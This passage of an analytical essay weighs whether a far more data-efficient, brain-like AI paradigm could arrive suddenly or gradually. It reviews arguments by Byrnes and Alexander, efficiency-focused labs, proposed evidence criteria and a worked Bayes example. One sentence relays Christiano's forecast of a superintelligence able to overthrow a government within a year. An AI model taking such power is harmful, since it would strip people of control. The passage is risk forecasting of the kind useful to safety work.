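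Byrnes therefore estimates that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. In calendar time, that could be two years at most, or no time at all if a single training run reached both.

The new method would attract little money or attention until it did something language models couldn't, so their success would help hide it. Its developers also wouldn't need customers to pay for computers, and might prefer improving the system to releasing it. Byrnes (2026) wrote in *My AGI safety research* on December 4 that this threat model had stayed basically the same since 2019.

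### The case for gradual progress

People who expect gradual progress reply that a weaker and less efficient version would come first. A large company could afford to train it long before anyone could do so on a gaming card. Suppose a brain-like method needs 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. By Carlsmith's central estimate, reaching an adult's ability would take:

1,000 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁷ FLOP

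OpenAI used almost that much to train GPT-6 Astra. If researchers then made the method three times as efficient every year, it would take more than six years to match the brain and almost seven more to reach Byrnes's $400 training run, so an expensive version would appear years before the $400 one.

Byrnes doubts that the method would need this long period of refinement, and argues in a note added in July 2026 that the steady efficiency gains of language models, to the extent they are real, come from their dependence on large amounts of data and computation. The main point of disagreement is probably how much less efficient the first working version would be than the final one. If it is within a factor of ten, there would be little time to notice it, but if it is 1,000 times worse, there could be years.

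Another reply, weaker than it first appears, is that the brain evolved through small changes. Most of those changes must have been useful to the animals that had them, so partial versions of the algorithm should also be useful. But engineers who copied a modern steam engine one part at a time might find that nothing moved until they added the last part, even though its inventors had started from simpler engines that worked. Also, a partial version that was useful to a rat might still be no better than a language model.

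Go programs played at amateur and then professional level for years before AlphaZero, so anyone watching the whole field had plenty of warning. Someone who agrees with Byrnes can answer that today's language models are like those older programs, and that nothing comparable to AlphaZero has appeared yet.

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend. In the past, developers adopted new methods when the old ones stopped improving with more computation. Large labs have little reason to risk switching while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while labs try ideas they already have, then more progress at about the same rate.

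Alexander also estimates when the next advance as big as the transformer might come, using a rule called Lindy's Law. In its simplest form, if a situation has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least *x* more is:

*t* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting at least three more years for an equally big advance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of one within three years. This estimate is based only on elapsed time, so it is a rough starting point.

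Part of Alexander's argument is a reason to expect less warning. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. The next method could use today's data centres from the start, so the time between a promising small result and a very capable large model might be much shorter.

Gradual progress can also be fast. Byrnes names Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, as a leading critic of sudden jumps. Yet Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Two other forecasters gave odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with Ege Erdil at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at over 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If any of them is right, AI systems inside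 large companies may be the ones to discover a new paradigm.

### What the record of small methods shows

The transformer is the best historical test of whether a new paradigm can be recognized early, and it partly supports both answers. On a single benchmark of small networks, it would have looked like an ordinary improvement. But researchers published the design, and its rise over the next five years was easy to follow.

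The newer small-scale methods haven't produced a sudden jump. BabyLM entries, Slowrun records and small puzzle networks have mostly improved in small steps, through refinements of known techniques. Gradualists would predict this, but so would Byrnes, who thinks nobody has found the important method yet. Years of small improvements are therefore weak evidence against a later jump.

A striking result from a small model does attract attention if its developers publish it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model became famous within months, and ARC Prize soon analyzed it in detail. But the team behind StochasticGoose, the small network that won ARC-AGI-3's preview contest, switched to a pretrained language model within a year. This fits Byrnes's view that language models draw people away from alternatives.

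To explain how a simple idea could escape well-funded researchers, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that had remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize. That example now counts against his argument, because the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

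Byrnes had expected language models to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine, and this result is strong evidence against that in mathematics. It also shows that a first solution can be enormous and then shrink by a factor of more than 200 in weeks. If learning algorithms behaved like that, an expensive version would come first, as the gradualists expect, but a cheap one would follow much sooner than six years later. (Shortening a proof may be far easier, since a computer can check every attempt.)

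Byrnes's argument also depends on what people compare the new method with. A system that learned from only as many words as a child hears and talked like a four-year-old would be useless as a product next to GPT-6 Astra, but it would be far ahead of everything else in BabyLM. Human-scale benchmarks remove language models' advantage of having more training data, so they could reveal a method that looked irrelevant to customers and investors.

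These benchmarks can give early signs of a new paradigm only if its developers take part. BabyLM accepts any design that can assign probabilities to text, but a system that learns mainly by acting might not be able to do that. ARC Prize pays winners only if they publish their code, which a secretive company wouldn't do. Byrnes adds that a system that never stops learning is hard to assess with one test, because it might fail a task today and work it out next week.

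### What efficiency-focused companies have published

Several well-funded companies are looking for such a method. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab founded in late 2025, raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October at a $6 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It had no product on sale by then. Its founders want to train models with less data and computation, and to use each chip more efficiently.

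The figures given by Flapping Airplanes are goals. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a broadcast, relays the claim that current models are thousands of times less efficient than people at learning new tasks. It also relays what would follow if the company improved data efficiency a millionfold. In TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*, the founders describe their approach as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it. Their most modest figure is a 10% gain in performance per chip, which they say would be very valuable. That gain would come from better chip software, which the company has been writing, and would not show how well a model learns.

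The valuation is weak evidence of a breakthrough. Suppose investors think that success would make the company worth $300 billion. They would then need to believe in only a 2% chance of success to justify a price of $6 billion:

2% × $300 billion = $6 billion

They may have seen unpublished results, but they could also pay this price without any.

AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised about $1 billion in March. The best independent evidence on LeCun's preferred approach is V-JEPA 2's weaker physics score after training on children's video, but that result covers only one model and didn't test anything AMI Labs has built. Stanciuc also mentions Flourish, which was reportedly raising about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, though better hardware alone could reduce energy use.

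Ndea, which Chollet co-founded, has contributed to published ablations of Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Other groups have measured their own systems. Sapient has published scores for the model and its language version, and Q Labs reported the 12.9-fold data saving in Slowrun. Case and Danger released the code of AlexNot, which they call a proof of concept. They propose combining symbolic methods with neural networks and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic methods.

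These companies complicate both forecasts. Alexander expected large labs to avoid new paradigms while language models keep improving, but investors are already funding other people's search for them. Byrnes expected a cheap method to need little funding, but companies that raise a billion dollars are easy to find, although their results may be hard to find.

### Grading the evidence

The criteria below don't come from any published standard. They are inferences from the results so far, and the thresholds are matters of judgement.

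| Strength | Result | What it would most likely mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | a high score on one benchmark, or a data saving of 10 to 50 times | better engineering |
| Moderate | a data saving of 1,000 times on knowledge and reasoning, with all resources counted and hidden tests passed | a much better way of learning, which might work only at small scale |
| Strong | the same, with an advantage that holds or grows over several scales, and success in unrelated domains | a paradigm that could become generally capable |

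### A thousandth of the data

An early sign would be a model trained on 100 million words that matches a current, well-tuned model trained on at least 100 billion, on knowledge and reasoning as well as grammar. This would show that the method gets far more out of each sentence than today's methods do.

The threshold is high because ordinary engineering has already cut the data needed by a factor of about ten in BabyLM, and several such gains might combine. A model that met it would still need far more data than a child. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), and a thousandth of that is still around a hundred times what a child hears.

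A test can exaggerate how much data a method saves if scores barely depend on the amount of training data, as when ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar. To rule this out, researchers could retrain the larger model on a thousandth of its text and check that its score falls sharply. A network too small to learn from all of its huge training set is also a poor baseline, as Qwen3-0.6B was for the diffusion models.

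Knowledge is harder to compare fairly, since the smaller corpus may not contain the answers. Researchers could add the same invented facts to both corpora, once each. They might write in one sentence that the town of Orrin lies upriver of Tam, and in another, far away in the corpus, that Tam lies upriver of Velk. They would then ask each model which town a boat drifting down from Orrin reaches last. The answer could not come from a teacher model's earlier training, and the learner would have to combine two facts that each appeared only once in its corpus.

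No published result comes close to a pass. The best BabyLM model of 2024 scored only a little above chance on world knowledge. Sapient's HRM-Text did well on a broader test, but that result would count only if its training set turned out to be small and to contain no text generated by larger models.

### All data and computation counted

Full accounts wouldn't prove that a method is new, but they would show who could use it. A child's brain does about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by age 12, at Carlsmith's central estimate. At Vakde's rental price and full speed, that costs:

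(4 × 10²³ FLOP) ÷ (10¹⁸ FLOP) × $0.67 ≈ $270,000

A small company could afford a method that matched a child in both data and computation. A method that matched a child in data but needed 1,000 times as much computation would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which only a large developer could afford. Either result would be remarkable, but only the first would create the risk that an unknown group could make the advance without anyone noticing.

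An account of what went into a result should include teacher models, failed trial runs, anything the programmers built in, and any model that selected the training examples, as Gemini did for one word-learning model.

The 67-cent price of Vakde's transformer comes closest to a full account of the computation used, though it presumably leaves out earlier trials. CompressARC comes closest to a full account of the data used. Both systems work only on grid puzzles.

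### An advantage that lasts as models grow

Researchers should repeat the comparison between the new and older methods at several dataset sizes, such as 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and retune the older method at each size. A data saving that grows with dataset size would be a stronger sign of a different way of learning than a saving that stays constant.

Suppose the data saving is a factor of 10 at 10 million words, 32 at 100 million and 100 at 1 billion. On that trend, it would reach 1,000 at 100 billion words. Nobody could check this directly, because the older method would need 100 trillion words, about five times the estimated training data of a leading model. Researchers would have to rely on the trend at smaller sizes, where poor tuning of the older method could easily create a false one. A test with a maximum score can also make a constant advantage appear to shrink.

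The transformer passed a version of this test against the LSTM. Among the newer data-saving methods, Kim's recipes have the best evidence, and their predicted advantage stays roughly constant.

### Unrelated domains without redesign

The same learning program should work on language, video and unfamiliar games, each time starting from random weights and learning from a human amount of experience. Developers could change only how it receives input and gives output. Byrnes compares this to a person learning to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot, who gets much better within a few hours without anyone redesigning their brain.

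Success across many domains would not be enough to indicate a new paradigm. Transformers already handle text, pictures and puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra can play games it has never seen, but they needed enormous training sets to do so. A developer could also get good results in many domains by combining a separate specialized system for each one in a single program. Testers could detect this by keeping one domain secret until the developers had finalized the design.

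Existing small methods have worked in new domains only after researchers adapted them. AlexNot needed a separate variant for differential equations, and the Stanford video model needed a hand-written procedure for each visual task. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's other successes, Sudoku and mazes, are also grid puzzles.

### Replication on hidden tests

An independent team should retrain the system with the developers' code and data, then test it on questions written after the design was final. Retraining would help confirm that the system learned from the data the developers listed, while running the finished model on hidden questions would confirm only its score. If the system keeps learning after training, the team should give it time to study and then test it again.

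Hidden tests can still mislead when they closely resemble public ones, or when teams submit hundreds of entries and report the best. ARC Prize's check of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model came close to this standard, because every run of that system includes training. The system kept most of its claimed score on the hidden puzzles, but ablations showed that its well-known hierarchical design wasn't responsible for that score.

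### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule shows why a result can be impressive and still be a poor sign. It says that:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if a new paradigm is near ÷ chance of the result if it isn't)

Here "near" means that a method far more data-efficient than today's will be generally capable within three years. Suppose the probability of that is 2%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

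One possible result is that a small network trained from scratch scores 60% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Another is that a single method learns language, vision and games from human-scale data and meets the other criteria, and an independent team confirms the result.

| | High puzzle score | Cross-domain result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if a new paradigm is near | 60% | 20% |
| Chance if it isn't | 30% | 0.2% |
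| Ratio | 2 | 100 |
| Probability afterwards | 3.9% | 67% |

The puzzle score hardly changes the probability that a new paradigm is near, even though it is three times as likely as the cross-domain result if one is, because ordinary engineering could easily produce it too. A run of puzzle scores wouldn't add much either, because the systems share training data and techniques, so their scores aren't independent evidence. Multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 2 would wrongly raise the probability from 2% to 95%.

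The 67% depends heavily on the independent check. Before anyone has repeated the work, the chance of a false or mistaken claim might be 2% instead of 0.2%. The ratio would then be only 10, and the result would raise the probability to only 17%.

The absence of a cross-domain result is much less informative. If none had appeared shortly before a deadline three years from now, the probability would fall only from 2% to 1.6% under these assumptions, because developers would have published such a result in advance only 20% of the time. Someone who agreed with Byrnes that the method would stay obscure until the end might put that chance at 2% rather than 20%, and the probability would then fall only to 1.96%.
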